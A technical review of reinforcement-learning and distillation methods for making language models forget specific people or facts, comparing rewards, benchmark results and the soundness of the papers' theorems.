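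Leaving out parts of ASRU had much the same effect as it did with RULE. GRPO without the change to the activations left the written forget score at 0.553, and changing the activations without GRPO left it at 0.577, so neither does much alone. Without a boundary set, the forget score fell to 0.225, but the retain score collapsed to 0.227. This time the average rating of the refusals went up, to 4.18, so the model does seem to have been refusing nearly everything. When Guang and colleagues replaced half of the boundary set with unrelated examples, both forgetting and retention got worse. The two sets of experiments used different models and different warm starts, so their agreement makes a fairly strong case for close boundary examples.

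### A policy for refusing

Guang and colleagues want the model to behave as if it had never learned about the person, yet their ideal policy refuses every forget question with probability 1. Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning*, object that methods such as RULE and ASRU "alter only the expressed behavior", and that a model that declines an open question may still pick the right answer from a list. ASRU's lower accuracy on classification questions suggests that it affects more than open questions, but the developers of these methods claim little more than the change in behavior that Chen and colleagues accept.

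Zhang and colleagues define unlearning as producing a model that no longer retains the information, but they call their own method's task "refusal policy learning" and contrast it with changing the model's internal representations. They take the method's success on unfamiliar questions to mean that the model has come to treat certain areas of knowledge as off-limits, which describes suppression. On the page that accompanies their code, they write that the model "implicitly learns a refusal policy from rewards". Pang and colleagues attribute the good results of RULE and ReRULE on TOFU to learning when to refuse "rather than directly erasing knowledge".

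## How can a reward discourage a fact without demanding a refusal?

RULE and its extensions reward a model for declining to answer. A model can also keep a fact out of its answers without declining to answer, for example by giving a wrong title or changing the subject. PURGE (Policy Unlearning through Relative Group Erasure), which Zaradoukas and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, rewards all such answers equally. It checks each answer against a list of words and phrases connected with the target. An answer that contains none of them earns a reward of 1, and any other answer earns 0.

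### The list and the training

Zaradoukas and colleagues build the list from the model's own answers. They take the questions that RWKU supplies about each target for supervised refusal training and have the model answer them normally. GPT-4 is then given the answers and the target's name, and picks out up to 100 names, titles, places, organisations and other attributes specific to the target. The prompt excludes generic terms such as "book" and "author", and suggests looking for book titles, film adaptations, co-authors and pseudonyms. After a manual check, the 50 most descriptive entries become the list.

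This keeps the list close to this particular model's knowledge of King. But the list may omit facts that none of the questions bring up, and according to the paper, such gaps can leave forgetting incomplete.

The rest is GRPO on the same questions. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Zaradoukas, Gabrielli and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, gives PURGE's default settings as eight rollouts per question and a KL coefficient of 0.001, a fortieth of DeepSeek's. The reward counts an entry of several words only if all of it appears in the answer. If "rich man" is on the list, an answer containing just "man" still earns 1.

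PURGE has no warm start, and for some targets it doesn't need one. The plot of average reward for King has a scale from 0.5 to 1.0, which suggests that about half of the original model's answers already avoided the terms on the list. At that rate, 99% of groups of eight contain both kinds of answer, so GRPO can compare them from the first step.

PURGE also has no boundary set. Every training question concerns the target, so training never rewards a correct answer about anyone else. Only the weak KL penalty and the narrowness of the list protect other knowledge. The list isn't perfectly narrow, since a film adaptation of a King novel can be on it and also be the right answer to a neighbour question about an actor's career.

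### Which answers earn the reward

Many answers to the question about King's first novel avoid the list. The model could say that it doesn't know, name another author's book, write a paragraph about 1970s horror fiction, or produce nonsense. It could also describe a 1974 novel about a bullied girl with telekinetic powers, which identifies *Carrie* to anyone who has read it. If none of these answers contains a listed entry, they all earn 1 and have the same advantage within a group. Training therefore tends to strengthen whichever of them the model already produced most often. This may explain the results in *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability* (Balbastre, Orduña and Pérez, 2026), where small Qwen2.5 models trained with this reward mostly gave refusals and avoidance, while a larger one gave broader answers that still leaked.

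In the examples that Zaradoukas and colleagues publish, the trained model gives wrong answers instead of refusing. When asked for Stephen King's first novel, it names *The Sun Also Rises*, which is by Ernest Hemingway. It gives 2012 as the year of an award King received in 2003. It names the University of Texas at Austin as Cindy Crawford's university instead of Northwestern. It also replaces *The Secret of My Success* with *Back to the Future*, both of which star Michael J. Fox.

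These answers resemble the guesses of a model that never learned the facts more closely than RULE's refusals do, but they don't prove the facts are gone. They are also false statements about real people, which a refusal would avoid.

Two of the examples show the limits of checking for listed words. The trained model calls Marie Osmond's debut single "Paper Rosie" instead of "Paper Roses", which would pass a check for the exact title but leaves the real one easy to guess. When asked which pen name the author of *The Stand* used, the original model answers Richard Bachman and the trained model answers Stephen King. The trained model's answer is wrong, but it names the person the model is supposed to have forgotten.

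The paper argues that PURGE suppresses more than the listed words because the reward applies to the whole answer, including the context in which those words usually occur. The changed award date slightly supports this, since GPT-4 searched mainly for names and titles, so the year was probably not on the list. But when discussing limitations, the paper acknowledges that the reward works on surface wording, doesn't directly capture paraphrases, and may only have made the knowledge harder to retrieve.

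### Results beside NPO

Zaradoukas and colleagues tested PURGE on Phi-3-Mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, and trained a separate copy to forget each person. The appendix plots the runs for 20 people. The table gives average ROUGE-L recall on RWKU's probes, on the same 0 to 100 scale as the earlier tables.

| Phi-3-Mini | Target: fill-in | Target: questions | Target: adversarial | Neighbours: fill-in | Neighbours: questions |
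|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.3 | 52.3 | 60.1 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Instruction only | 50.2 | 51.4 | 48.4 | 56.6 | 58.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 46.7 | 48.8 | 58.4 | 48.9 | 53.9 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 52.2 | 51.6 | 60.0 | 52.7 | 54.2 |
| Supervised refusal training | 45.4 | 47.9 | 55.6 | 49.9 | 54.4 |
| NPO | 29.6 | 25.7 | 36.9 | 43.1 | 45.7 |
| PURGE | 42.8 | 42.2 | 48.1 | 51.3 | 52.5 |

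PURGE lowers the model's scores on the target by 5.5 points on fill-in-the-blank sentences, 10.1 on plain questions and 12.0 on adversarial questions. It lowers scores on eight of the nine kinds of adversarial question. The trained model still keeps about four fifths of its original score on plain questions. NPO lowers the three scores by more than twice as much on average, with drops of 18.7, 26.6 and 23.2 points. NPO also lowers scores on neighbouring subjects, by 6.7 and 8.1 points on the two kinds of probe. PURGE raises one of those scores by 1.5 points and lowers the other by 1.3.

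These figures don't show whether PURGE strikes a better balance than NPO or simply changes the model less. A gentler NPO run would cause less forgetting and less damage. If both effects shrank in proportion, an NPO run that caused as much forgetting as PURGE would lower scores on neighbouring knowledge by about three points. PURGE doesn't lower these scores on average, but three points is small compared with the variation between people, which has a standard deviation of more than 20 points.

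The other baselines are a weak test because they barely changed the model. Gradient ascent used a learning rate of 6 × 10⁻⁸, about a thirtieth of NPO's, and cut the question score by only 3.5 points. In RWKU's tests on Llama 3 8B, gradient ascent had cut that score by more than half. Instructing the model to behave as if the person were unknown required no training and did almost as well as PURGE on adversarial questions.

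PURGE did slight damage outside the target. General knowledge fell from 68.0 to 64.4, the lowest score of any method in the comparison, and truthfulness fell from 34.8 to 32.7. Factual recall rose from 38.3 to 42.3. PURGE also had the highest fluency score, 140.9 compared with 133.6 for the original model, which the paper takes as evidence of more natural writing. But RWKU measures fluency by the variety of two-word and three-word sequences, so a higher score means the text is more varied, not necessarily more natural.

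The results on TOFU, from a version of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, are less encouraging.

| TOFU | p-value against retrained model | Truth-ratio score | Overall usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 1.9 × 10⁻²² | 0.475 | 0.599 |
| PURGE | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 0.484 | 0.599 |
| NPO | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.538 | 0.596 |
| Retrained model | 1 | 0.627 | 0.591 |

PURGE moves the truth-ratio score about 6% of the way from that of the model before unlearning to that of the retrained model, while NPO moves it about 41%. PURGE preserves almost all of the model's usefulness, but on this test it hardly changes which claims about the authors the model assigns high probability to. Zaradoukas and colleagues call the result stable and competitive, which is fair only in comparison with the weaker methods they tested.

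### Tokens, model size and the choice of list

Zaradoukas and colleagues' most prominent efficiency claim for PURGE is that it needs up to 46 times fewer tokens per target than other methods. They count 13,245 tokens for PURGE's forget data, 16,139 for supervised refusal training, 298,067 each for gradient ascent and NPO, and 615,585 for direct preference optimisation.

The count appears to cover only the prepared dataset, not the answers that the model generates during training. The plot for King runs to about 1,000 steps. With one question per step, eight answers per question and 100 tokens per answer, that run would generate 800,000 tokens, about 60 times the reported figure. NPO's three passes over its data come to about 894,000 tokens. PURGE therefore saves a lot of data collection, but the count is a poor measure of computing time. It also leaves out the work of GPT-4 and of the people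 who check its lists.

Zaradoukas and colleagues tested the effect of model size by applying PURGE to Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. After training, the larger models scored higher on all three kinds of probe about the target, while general abilities held up. The paper concludes that unwanted knowledge is harder to remove from larger models. That may be true, but the plot shows only the scores after training. A larger model usually starts with more knowledge about a famous person, so it could lose the same share and still score higher.

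They also repeated the King run with five other language models making the list. The choice of model seems to matter, although they concluded that it has little effect. On fill-in-the-blank sentences, the trained model scored 26.8 with DeepSeek R1's list and 46.4 with either Claude 4.5 Sonnet's or Gemini 3's. That gap is more than three times PURGE's average improvement on such sentences. R1's list also led to the lowest score on neighbouring fill-in-the-blank sentences, 46.7, compared with 56.7 to 70.0 for the others. These results cover only one person, so chance may explain part of the spread.

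### A bound on leakage

PURGE comes with two main theorems. The first concerns leakage, the probability that an answer to a training question contains a listed entry. Let $p$ be the original model's leakage and $p_t$ the leakage after $t$ updates. The theorem imagines that after each update, a share $\alpha$ of the answers still comes from the original model. It then claims that

$$p_{t+1}\ \le\ (1-\alpha)(1-\eta\varepsilon)\,p_t+\alpha p,$$

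where η is the step size and ε is the clip. GRPO doesn't mix in answers from the original model, so α is really zero. Zaradoukas and colleagues argue that the KL penalty, noise in the reward and the small number of samples have a similar effect, and they use the theorem to explain why some leakage remains.

From this inequality, the paper concludes only that leakage eventually ends up no higher than it started. The inequality actually implies a tighter limit. Setting $p_{t+1}=p_t=p_\infty$ in the worst case gives

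$$p_\infty\big[1-(1-\alpha)(1-\eta\varepsilon)\big]=\alpha p \quad\Rightarrow\quad p_\infty=\frac{\alpha p}{\alpha+\eta\varepsilon(1-\alpha)}.$$

With α = 0.1 and ηε = 0.2, the limit is 0.1 / 0.28, or about 0.36 of the original leakage. The paper does not derive this limit because its proof omits a factor of $1-\eta\varepsilon$ from a sum.

How strong the tighter limit is depends on what η means. In the description of the algorithm, η is the number of updates per batch. With one update and a clip of 0.2, ηε is the 0.2 used above. In the theorem, however, η is a step size, and in the table of settings it is the learning rate. That table gives no learning rate for PURGE, but NPO's is 2 × 10⁻⁶. At that rate, ηε is 4 × 10⁻⁷ and the limit is 0.999996 of the original leakage, which is practically no reduction.

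The version of the theorem without mixing has the same problem. In that version, each update multiplies leakage by $1-\eta\varepsilon$, so leakage approaches zero. At NPO's learning rate, 1,000 updates would guarantee a 0.04% reduction, and halving the leakage would take about 1.7 million updates. Real training is much faster, so the theorem doesn't explain its speed.

The inequality also depends on the proof's underived claim that a reward of 0 and the clip together make every answer containing a listed entry less likely by at least the factor $1-\eta\varepsilon$. But the clip limits how much an update can gain from changing an answer's probability and doesn't force any change. If all eight rollouts contain a listed entry, the reward has no effect.

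As an empirical check, the paper reports that the average reward rose during training. The average reward is 1 minus the leakage, so leakage fell on the training questions. Any successful training with this reward would raise the average, so the check doesn't test the predicted rate or the reason for the fall.

### A bound on lost ability

The second theorem limits the damage to other abilities. Let $u$ be any score between 0 and 1 for an answer, and $\Delta_u$ the change in its average over questions from the retain set. Then

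$$\Delta_u\ \le\ \sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\theta'}\,\|\,\pi_{\theta^*})},$$

where $\pi_{\theta^*}$ is the original model and $\pi_{\theta'}$ the trained one. This is a standard result called Pinsker's inequality, and it is correct if the KL divergence compares the two models' probabilities for whole answers to those same questions. Zaradoukas and colleagues insert a measured KL of about 0.05, which gives 0.158, and conclude that usefulness falls by at most about 16%.

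The measured value almost certainly describes single tokens. The paper uses the same per-token estimate as DeepSeek and averages it over the tokens of an answer. To get the divergence for a whole answer, one has to add up the expected values for all its tokens. For an answer of 100 tokens,

$$\mathrm{KL}\approx100\times0.05=5,\qquad \sqrt{\tfrac12\times5}\approx1.58.$$

For answers longer than about 40 tokens, the bound exceeds 1 and is uninformative, because a score between 0 and 1 can't change by more than 1 anyway. For a test whose answer is a single letter, 0.158 could still be the right bound, provided the models also differed by 0.05 on that test's questions.

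The reported training curves support this reading. PURGE's reward is a score between 0 and 1, so the same inequality applies to it on the training questions. If 0.05 were the KL divergence for whole answers, the average reward could not rise by more than 0.158. The reward axis in the plot for King runs from 0.5 to 1.0, and Zaradoukas and colleagues describe a steady increase. A rise across most of that range would exceed that limit.

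The KL also appears to have been measured on the wrong questions. It was logged during training, when every question concerned the target, but the theorem is about questions whose answers should survive. A model could change little on King questions and a lot on others, or the reverse. The proof also assumes a cap on the divergence, whereas a penalty only discourages it. In some runs the divergence spiked to much higher values, and those runs produced the worst models. Finally, the algorithm as described replaces the reference model with the current one at the start of each outer round, so with more than one round the penalty wouldn't measure the distance from the original model.

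Even if the bound holds, it is looser than the paper suggests. It allows the truthfulness score to fall by 0.158 from its original 0.348, a 45% drop. The good results on neighbouring subjects are better evidence than the theorem that PURGE does little damage.

Zaradoukas and colleagues add a third theorem in the appendix, claiming that PURGE's average loss approaches that of a model retrained without the target. The argument works for any fixed comparison model, including the original one, so the result isn't specific to the retrained model. The theorem's training objective also includes a loss on ordinary tasks, although PURGE's reward contains no such term. The researchers acknowledge that they can't test the theorem on a large language model.

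### Rewards for partial success

The all-or-nothing reward gives no credit for a near miss. If one answer names *Carrie* and another names *Carrie*, *The Shining* and Richard Bachman, both earn 0. In July 2026, *Beyond Binary Rewards* proposed two graded alternatives. The first depends on how many times listed entries occur in the answer:

$$r=\exp(-m/\tau)$$

Here $m$ is the number of matches and τ controls how quickly the reward falls. With τ at 0.5, an answer earns 1 if it has no matches, $e^{-2}$ (about 0.135) if it has one, and $e^{-4}$ (about 0.018) if it has two.

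The difference matters most when every answer in a group leaks. Suppose four of eight answers contain one match and four contain two. Under the original reward, they all earn 0 and the model learns nothing. Under the exponential reward, the first four have an advantage of +1 and the others −1. GRPO enlarges small differences in reward because it divides by the group's standard deviation. If instead one answer is clean and seven have a single match each, the two rewards give the same advantages.

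The drawback of this extra signal is that it tends to favor short answers, which usually contain fewer listed entries than long ones. For example, "*Carrie*" on its own scores higher than a paragraph that mentions *Carrie* and two other novels. When all the answers leak, the model may learn to be brief before it learns to avoid the title.

Of the six values of τ tested, 0.5 gave the most forgetting. Larger values penalised leakage too lightly, and 0.1 gave weak forgetting because it makes the reward nearly all-or-nothing again. The weak result at 0.1 is hard to reconcile with the convergence analysis in the appendix, where the number of steps needed grows with the square of τ, so training at 0.1 should take a twenty-fifth as long as at 0.5. In that analysis, the size of the learning signal is proportional to 1/τ, but GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels most of that effect.

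The second reward takes account of which entries appear. It uses PageRank, the algorithm Google developed to rank web pages by the links between them. A language model turns each entry into a vector, and the method links entries whose vectors are similar. PageRank then follows a random walk along these links that keeps returning to the target's name. Entries that the walk visits often get a high weight. The reward starts at 1 and loses the weight of each listed entry that appears, but never falls below 0:

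$$r=\max\Big(0,\ 1-\sum_j w_j\,\mathbb{1}[\text{entry } j \text{ appears}]\Big)$$

An answer containing two central entries, each with a weight of 0.9, gets a reward of 0, while an answer containing two peripheral entries, each with a weight of 0.1, gets 0.8. The exponential reward would be the same for both answers.

The list for King has 61 entries in this study, and ordinary PageRank gives the top five 34% of the total weight. The preferred variant, PageRank-Softmax, spreads the weight more evenly while keeping the order. The paper describes the resulting weights as a probability distribution. If they add up to 1, an answer that names one entry of average weight still earns a reward of about 0.98. GRPO can learn from the small difference between that reward and the reward for an answer that names no entries, but a high average reward would no longer mean that the model rarely leaks.

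### Faster forgetting and a doubtful baseline

PageRank-Softmax mainly made unlearning faster. Zaradoukas and colleagues averaged the percentage improvement over the original model across the three kinds of target probe. After 100 steps, this average was 25.2% with PageRank-Softmax and 13.3% with the original reward. PageRank-Softmax reached 37.1% after 500 steps, and the original reward took 1,500 steps to reach the same level. After 1,500 steps, the two scores were much closer together.

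| Phi-3-Mini, graded-reward study | Target: fill-in | Target: questions | Target: adversarial | Neighbours: fill-in | Neighbours: questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.7 | 53.9 | 62.9 | 60.4 | 53.7 |
| PURGE's 0-or-1 reward | 37.2 | 36.5 | 40.8 | 45.8 | 50.4 |
| Exponential | 37.9 | 38.2 | 41.7 | 47.4 | 49.5 |
| PageRank-Softmax | 34.6 | 35.0 | 39.0 | 47.3 | 49.8 |

In the final scores, the exponential reward is slightly worse than the original on all three target probes, and ordinary PageRank is worse on one, although the abstract states that both new rewards consistently outperform the original. Only PageRank-Softmax beats the original on all three, by 1.5 to 2.6 points. With standard deviations of 14 points or more across 20 people, that advantage could be due to chance. The early difference in speed is larger and more convincing.

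The list needs more than the target's name, because training a model not to say "Stephen King" does much less to stop it from naming his books. One variant puts all the weight on the highest-ranked entry, so the other entries carry no penalty. Its final score on fill-in-the-blank sentences was 46.7, the worst of the PageRank variants.

The size of the improvement over the original model is doubtful, because some of the original model's figures seem to be on a different scale. Its fluency is 33.8, while every trained model scores about 132. Its membership-inference score is about −10, compared with about −40 for the trained models. The study reports both measures as sums over targets. Dividing the original model's figures by 5 and the trained models' by 20 gives nearly equal fluency, about 6.8 and 6.6, and membership-inference scores of about −2.0 for both. The simplest explanation is that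 the original model's row covers five people and the other rows cover 20.

If so, the drop from 65.7 to 34.6 compares different groups of people. In the first PURGE study, the untrained Phi-3-Mini scored 48.3 on such sentences, and a fall from there to 34.6 would be 13.7 points instead of 31.1. This comparison is rough because the truthfulness scores suggest that the evaluation also changed between the studies. The comparison among the three rewards doesn't use the original model's row, so it is unaffected.

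The apparent harm to neighbouring knowledge is uncertain for the same reason. Scores on neighbouring fill-in-the-blank sentences fall from 60.4 to between 45.8 and 47.4 with the rewards in the table, but the original model in the first study scored only 49.8. Scores are still lower when compared with 49.8, whereas the first study found a small gain. Zaradoukas and colleagues attribute the loss to the training objective rather than the choice of reward. That is plausible, because all of these rewards score only answers about the target, so none gives credit for answering a neighbouring question correctly.

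## Can training target the fact itself and not the whole answer?

RULE and PURGE both score an answer as a whole. If a rollout reads "Stephen King's first published novel is *Carrie*" and earns a low reward, GRPO gives every token in it the same negative advantage. Training then pushes down the probabilities of "published" and "novel" as hard as that of the title, although only the title carries the fact. *What Should LLMs Forget* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 9.3% of tokens in the original Llama model's answers about RWKU's targets express the knowledge to be forgotten. The paper proposes KARU (Knowledge Association Reinforcement Unlearning), which gives each token its own reward.

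The uniform push does less harm than it might seem to, because ordinary words appear in both high-reward and low-reward answers, so the pushes on them partly cancel over many rollouts. Xu and colleagues found a pattern that fits this when they compared the next-token probabilities of RULE's model with those of the original on 300 questions about King. The KL divergence averaged 0.770 where a fact was due and 0.246 elsewhere, so a reward for the whole answer already changes the model's predictions most where facts are due. KARU widens the gap, with averages of 1.133 and 0.219.

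### Deriving a reward for each token

KARU's target is what Xu and colleagues call a knowledge association: the model's probability distribution over the next token at the point where the fact first appears. For the King question, that is the distribution after the words "Stephen King's first published novel is". If the title were a single token, the original model might give it a probability of 0.8, and a model that never read about King might give it 0.01. Forgetting means making the first distribution match the second. The KL divergence measures the gap:

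$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_v \pi_\theta(v)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v)}{\pi_{\text{never}}(v)}$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, and $\pi_{\text{never}}$ is the model that never learned the fact. Differentiating gives two terms. One of them is the total change in all the probabilities, which is zero because they always add up to 1. The other is

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{v\sim\pi_\theta}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v)}{\pi_{\text{never}}(v)}\;\nabla\log\pi_\theta(v)\right].$$

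Reinforcement learning follows a gradient of the same form, with a reward in place of the logarithm. Training that lowers $\mathcal{L}$ is therefore the same as training with the reward

$$r(v)=\log\pi_{\text{never}}(v)-\log\pi_\theta(v).$$

In the example, *Carrie* gets a reward of log(0.01/0.8), or about −4.4. Another title, with a probability of 0.01 under the trained model and 0.04 under the other model, gets about +1.4. Once the two models assign the same probabilities, every reward is zero and training stops by itself.

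Nobody has the model that never learned about King, so KARU keeps only the sign of this reward:

| Token in the answer | Question about the target | Question to keep answering |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a refusal | +1 | −1 |
| Listed knowledge | −1 | +1 |
| Anything else | 0 | 0 |

A program that recognises names in text builds the knowledge list from the forget set's questions and answers. A clean-up step then merges different mentions of the same thing and adds missing answers. The refusal phrases come from RULE. When a refusal includes the target's name, the name counts as part of the refusal.

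The −1 follows from the derivation, since a model that never read about King would find *Carrie* less likely, but the +1 does not. Xu and colleagues justify the +1 by noting that earlier work encourages refusals, which amounts to assuming a reference model that refuses, unlike a retrained one. Using fixed values also removes the stopping point, because *Carrie* still earns −1 after its probability has fallen to the right level.

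How narrowly the reward acts depends on which tokens it is credited to. KARU's main formula gives each token only its own reward. But in their analysis of the training signal, Xu and colleagues also credit each token with the rewards of all later tokens, a common practice in reinforcement learning because earlier words influence later ones. The −1 for *Carrie* then applies to every word before it as well. Because the title comes last in the example sentence, the whole sentence gets much the same push as before. KARU's advantage over RULE would then come in longer answers, where the words after the last listed fact get no push.

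### Flattening the distribution and protecting neighbours

Lowering the probability of *Carrie* may simply hand it to *The Shining*, leaving the model as confident as before. KARU therefore adds a second term that raises the entropy of the distribution wherever a listed knowledge token appears in an answer:

$$H=-\sum_v \pi_\theta(v)\log\pi_\theta(v)$$

Entropy is low when one token has most of the probability and high when many tokens share it. To see how entropy differs when a model doesn't know a fact, Xu and colleagues compared 50 real facts with 50 invented by GPT-5.5. The average entropy was 1.42 for the real facts, equivalent to a choice among about four equally likely tokens, and 3.96 for the invented ones, equivalent to about 52. The flattening term raises entropy without a set limit or a target such as 3.96, and only its weight relative to the other rewards limits its effect. To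 save computation, it uses only the 50 or 100 most likely tokens out of about 128,000.

Both forgetting terms act only where a sampled answer contains listed knowledge, so they don't act on a clean refusal. KARU starts from RULE's refusal-trained model, and that training had already reduced the share of knowledge tokens in answers about the target from 9.3% to 4.4%. The more often the model refuses, the less often training reaches the point after "first published novel is". The model's next-token distribution there could stay largely unchanged, and the refusals would hide this.

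The third part of KARU protects neighbouring knowledge. Xu and colleagues found that retain examples whose internal representations lie close to those of the forget set lose the most during unlearning. KARU ranks the retain examples by this distance and samples the nearest ones more often, with weight

$$w=1+\beta\,\max\!\left(0,\;1-\frac{\text{rank}}{\alpha N}\right),$$

where $N$ is the number of retain examples and α the share that gets extra weight. In the GRPO runs on RWKU, α is 10% and β is 3. The nearest example therefore comes up almost four times as often as a distant one, and an example halfway through the nearest tenth comes up 2.5 times as often. The distances changed by only 1.1% on average during training, so one calculation at the start is enough.

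### Results, and a second look at RULE and NPO

On Llama 3 8B, KARU forgets more than RULE and retains about as much. Xu and colleagues reran RULE and NPO and got different results than the RULE paper reports.

| Llama 3 8B | Forget: fill-in | Forget: questions | Forget: adversarial | Forget: average | Retain: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO, from RULE's paper | 46.6 | 39.0 | 35.3 | 40.3 | 75.1 |
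| NPO, rerun | 38.7 | 22.9 | 33.0 | 31.5 | 72.1 |
| RULE with GRPO, from RULE's paper | 28.0 | 16.8 | 38.3 | 27.7 | 73.7 |
| RULE with GRPO, rerun | 32.7 | 23.7 | 41.1 | 32.5 | 71.9 |
| KARU with PPO | 25.1 | 13.5 | 32.5 | 23.7 | 67.7 |
| KARU with GRPO | 22.5 | 11.2 | 34.0 | 22.6 | 71.1 |

In RULE's paper, NPO trailed RULE by 12.6 points on forgetting. In the rerun, NPO is one point ahead and retains slightly more. So a 2024 method that trains on fixed texts matches reinforcement learning with a refusal reward, at least on this model. Not every older method did better in the rerun, since SimNPO's score worsened from 40.1 to 44.7. Most likely, these scores depend heavily on training settings, and differences of five or ten points between papers are weak evidence of how the methods compare.

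KARU leads RULE by 9.9 points in the rerun but by only 5.1 points against RULE's published score. Its lead over the rerun of NPO comes entirely from fill-in-the-blank sentences and plain questions. On adversarial questions, NPO scores 33.0 and KARU with GRPO scores 34.0.

The evidence for KARU is clearer on the other models. On Qwen2.5-7B, the forget score was 43.5 with RULE and 29.0 with KARU, both using GRPO. The score on adversarial questions also improved, from 49.1 to 31.1. The retain score fell from 49.6 to 46.8, still above NPO's 41.8. On the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, the forget score fell from 33.8 to 27.0 and the retain score from 52.5 to 49.5.

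On the Harry Potter part of MUSE, KARU with GRPO had a retain score of 60.0 and RULE had 55.6. Both had forget scores close to zero on questions about the novels. Xu and colleagues measured the original model's retain score at 71.0, so RULE lost about 15 points. RULE's paper gives the original model's score as 55.2, but that figure is doubtful.

Adding the parts of KARU to RULE one at a time gives an idea of what each contributes.

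| Version (GRPO) | Forget: average | Forget: adversarial | Retain: average |
|---|---|---|---|
| RULE, rerun | 32.5 | 41.1 | 71.9 |
| With token rewards | 25.6 | 36.2 | 70.4 |
| With flattening as well | 22.1 | 31.5 | 65.3 |
| With neighbour sampling as well | 22.6 | 34.0 | 71.1 |

The token rewards account for 6.9 points of the 9.9-point improvement, with little downside. Flattening adds another 3.5 points but damages related knowledge, and neighbour sampling repairs most of that damage. Under PPO, the token rewards gained only 2.6 points and worsened the score on adversarial questions from 34.2 to 39.0, so their benefit depends on the algorithm. Neighbour sampling was only ever added last, so it might have helped plain RULE just as much.

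The experiments also leave out the most informative comparison, a version without the reward for refusal words. KARU is meant to change the distribution behind a fact, but it starts with a model trained to refuse and rewards it for refusing. When asked where King was born, the trained model answers that this is not something it "was designed to know". Human raters gave that reply 5 out of 5, and gave 3 to the NPO model's reply that Stephen Hawking was born in Oxford. KARU's low forget scores could come from a flatter distribution, more reliable refusals, or both.

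### A teacher that grades every token

KARU reduces its ideal reward to a sign because the model that never learned the fact doesn't exist. Several groups have instead found a substitute for that model, using on-policy distillation. In this method a student model writes an answer and a teacher model grades each token. *Muted Distillation* (2026), which applies the method to software agents, gives the grade as

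$$A_t=\log\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t)-\log\pi_{\text{student}}(y_t),$$

where both models see the same prompt and the same answer up to token $y_t$. This is KARU's ideal reward with the teacher in place of the model that never learned. For unlearning, the teacher is usually a frozen copy of the original model with an extra instruction in its prompt, telling it to withhold the target knowledge. The student never sees the instruction and has to learn to behave as if it had.

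*LEAF-OPD* (Pang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) applies this to text. The student learns to match the instructed teacher on questions about the target, and the same teacher without the instruction on other questions. The method needs only one rollout per question because the teacher's grades replace the comparison within a group of rollouts.

An instructed teacher can give only a weak training signal against the fact itself. Pang and colleagues give the example of a question about where an invented author, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, was born. The instructed model refuses when it answers alone. But if the student has already written "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in", the teacher assigns "Kuwait" a fairly high probability as the next token, despite the instruction. As a result, it strongly discourages the first token of the answer but barely discourages the fact.

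They measure the problem by comparing the teacher's log-probability for each token of the original answer with and without the instruction. A teacher passes if the instruction lowers the log-probability by more than 1 per token on average, both over the whole answer and over its second half. A drop of 1 makes a token roughly 2.7 times less likely. Teachers that fail get a short round of supervised training to refuse more firmly when instructed.

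Strengthening the teacher made a large difference on TOFU's easiest task. Llama 2 7B's overlap with the answers it was supposed to forget was 0.74 with a weak teacher and 0.003 with a strengthened one. The strengthened teacher scored 0.93 without its instruction, so the forgetting came from the distillation and not from the preparatory training.

The direction of the KL divergence matters when the teacher is weak. The score of 0.74 came from averaging over the student's probabilities, which gives little weight to a refusal the student almost never produces. Averaging over the teacher's probabilities instead lowered the score to 0.04. In that version, if the teacher gives a high probability to opening with an apology, the student can learn to do the same even if it has never sampled one. This avoids the problem of rare refusals that makes a warm start necessary for RULE.

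On RWKU, LEAF-OPD reached a forget score of 16.0 and a retain score of 77.1 with Llama 3 8B, better than KARU on both. The two methods used different training data, though, because Pang and colleagues had another language model write new questions for each person. They took their scores for RULE and NPO from RULE's paper, not from the rerun. LEAF-OPD did less well on MUSE's news articles, where the retain score dropped from 55.2 to 32.5.

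It is not settled how much of the answer the teacher should grade. *DUET* (2026) distils an instructed teacher only at the first token, using the teacher's most likely candidates. In its tests, distilling later tokens too brought little extra forgetting and damaged general ability. In LEAF-OPD's tests on Llama 2, grading only the first token with a weak teacher worked much worse than the full method. Overlap with the forgotten answers was 0.45 or 0.92, depending on the direction of the divergence, compared with 0.003 for the full method. A first token may be enough to start a refusal, but grading only that token doesn't teach the model what to do once it has begun a sentence about the target.

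However much of the answer the training covers, the student learns from a teacher model that knows the answer and is instructed not to give it. A student that copies this teacher perfectly learns to withhold the answer. Chen and colleagues, who criticised RULE and ASRU for changing only behaviour, try to address this by training the model's knowledge and its behaviour separately. Their method, FASD (Forget-Aware Self-Distillation), works on models that take images as well as text. One part is on-policy distillation from a teacher told that the information is unavailable. This teacher tends to complete an answer that the student has begun, so Chen and colleagues remove the target's tokens from the teacher's distribution before the student learns from it.

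The other part uses the correct sentence instead of the model's own answers. It supplies the text up to the fact, such as "The person's name is", and lowers the probability of the name with a loss like NPO's, applied only to the name. This lets training reach the fact even if the model no longer mentions it, which KARU can't do.

The method needs both parts to work well. Chen and colleagues made the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL choose among four options without the option to refuse. It chose the correct answer 15.8% of the time after training with both parts, 50.0% with only the distillation, and 58.3% with only the loss on the fact. The model trained with only the distillation still scored 4.10 out of 5 for its refusals to open questions. Teaching the model to refuse therefore left much of its ability to recognise the answer, as did making the answer less likely in one particular sentence.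 Even the full method carried over only partly to the benchmark's separate test questions, where accuracy fell from 60.8% to 40.0%.

In *CUSE*, Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026) train entirely on-policy but give the teacher's grades more weight on the tokens that carry the fact. They find those tokens without a word list by replacing the face in the picture, or the name in the question, and measuring how much this lowers the probability the original model gives each token of the answer. The probability of a person's name drops sharply, while the probability of a description of their coat hardly changes. The most sensitive tokens get three times the weight of the least sensitive.

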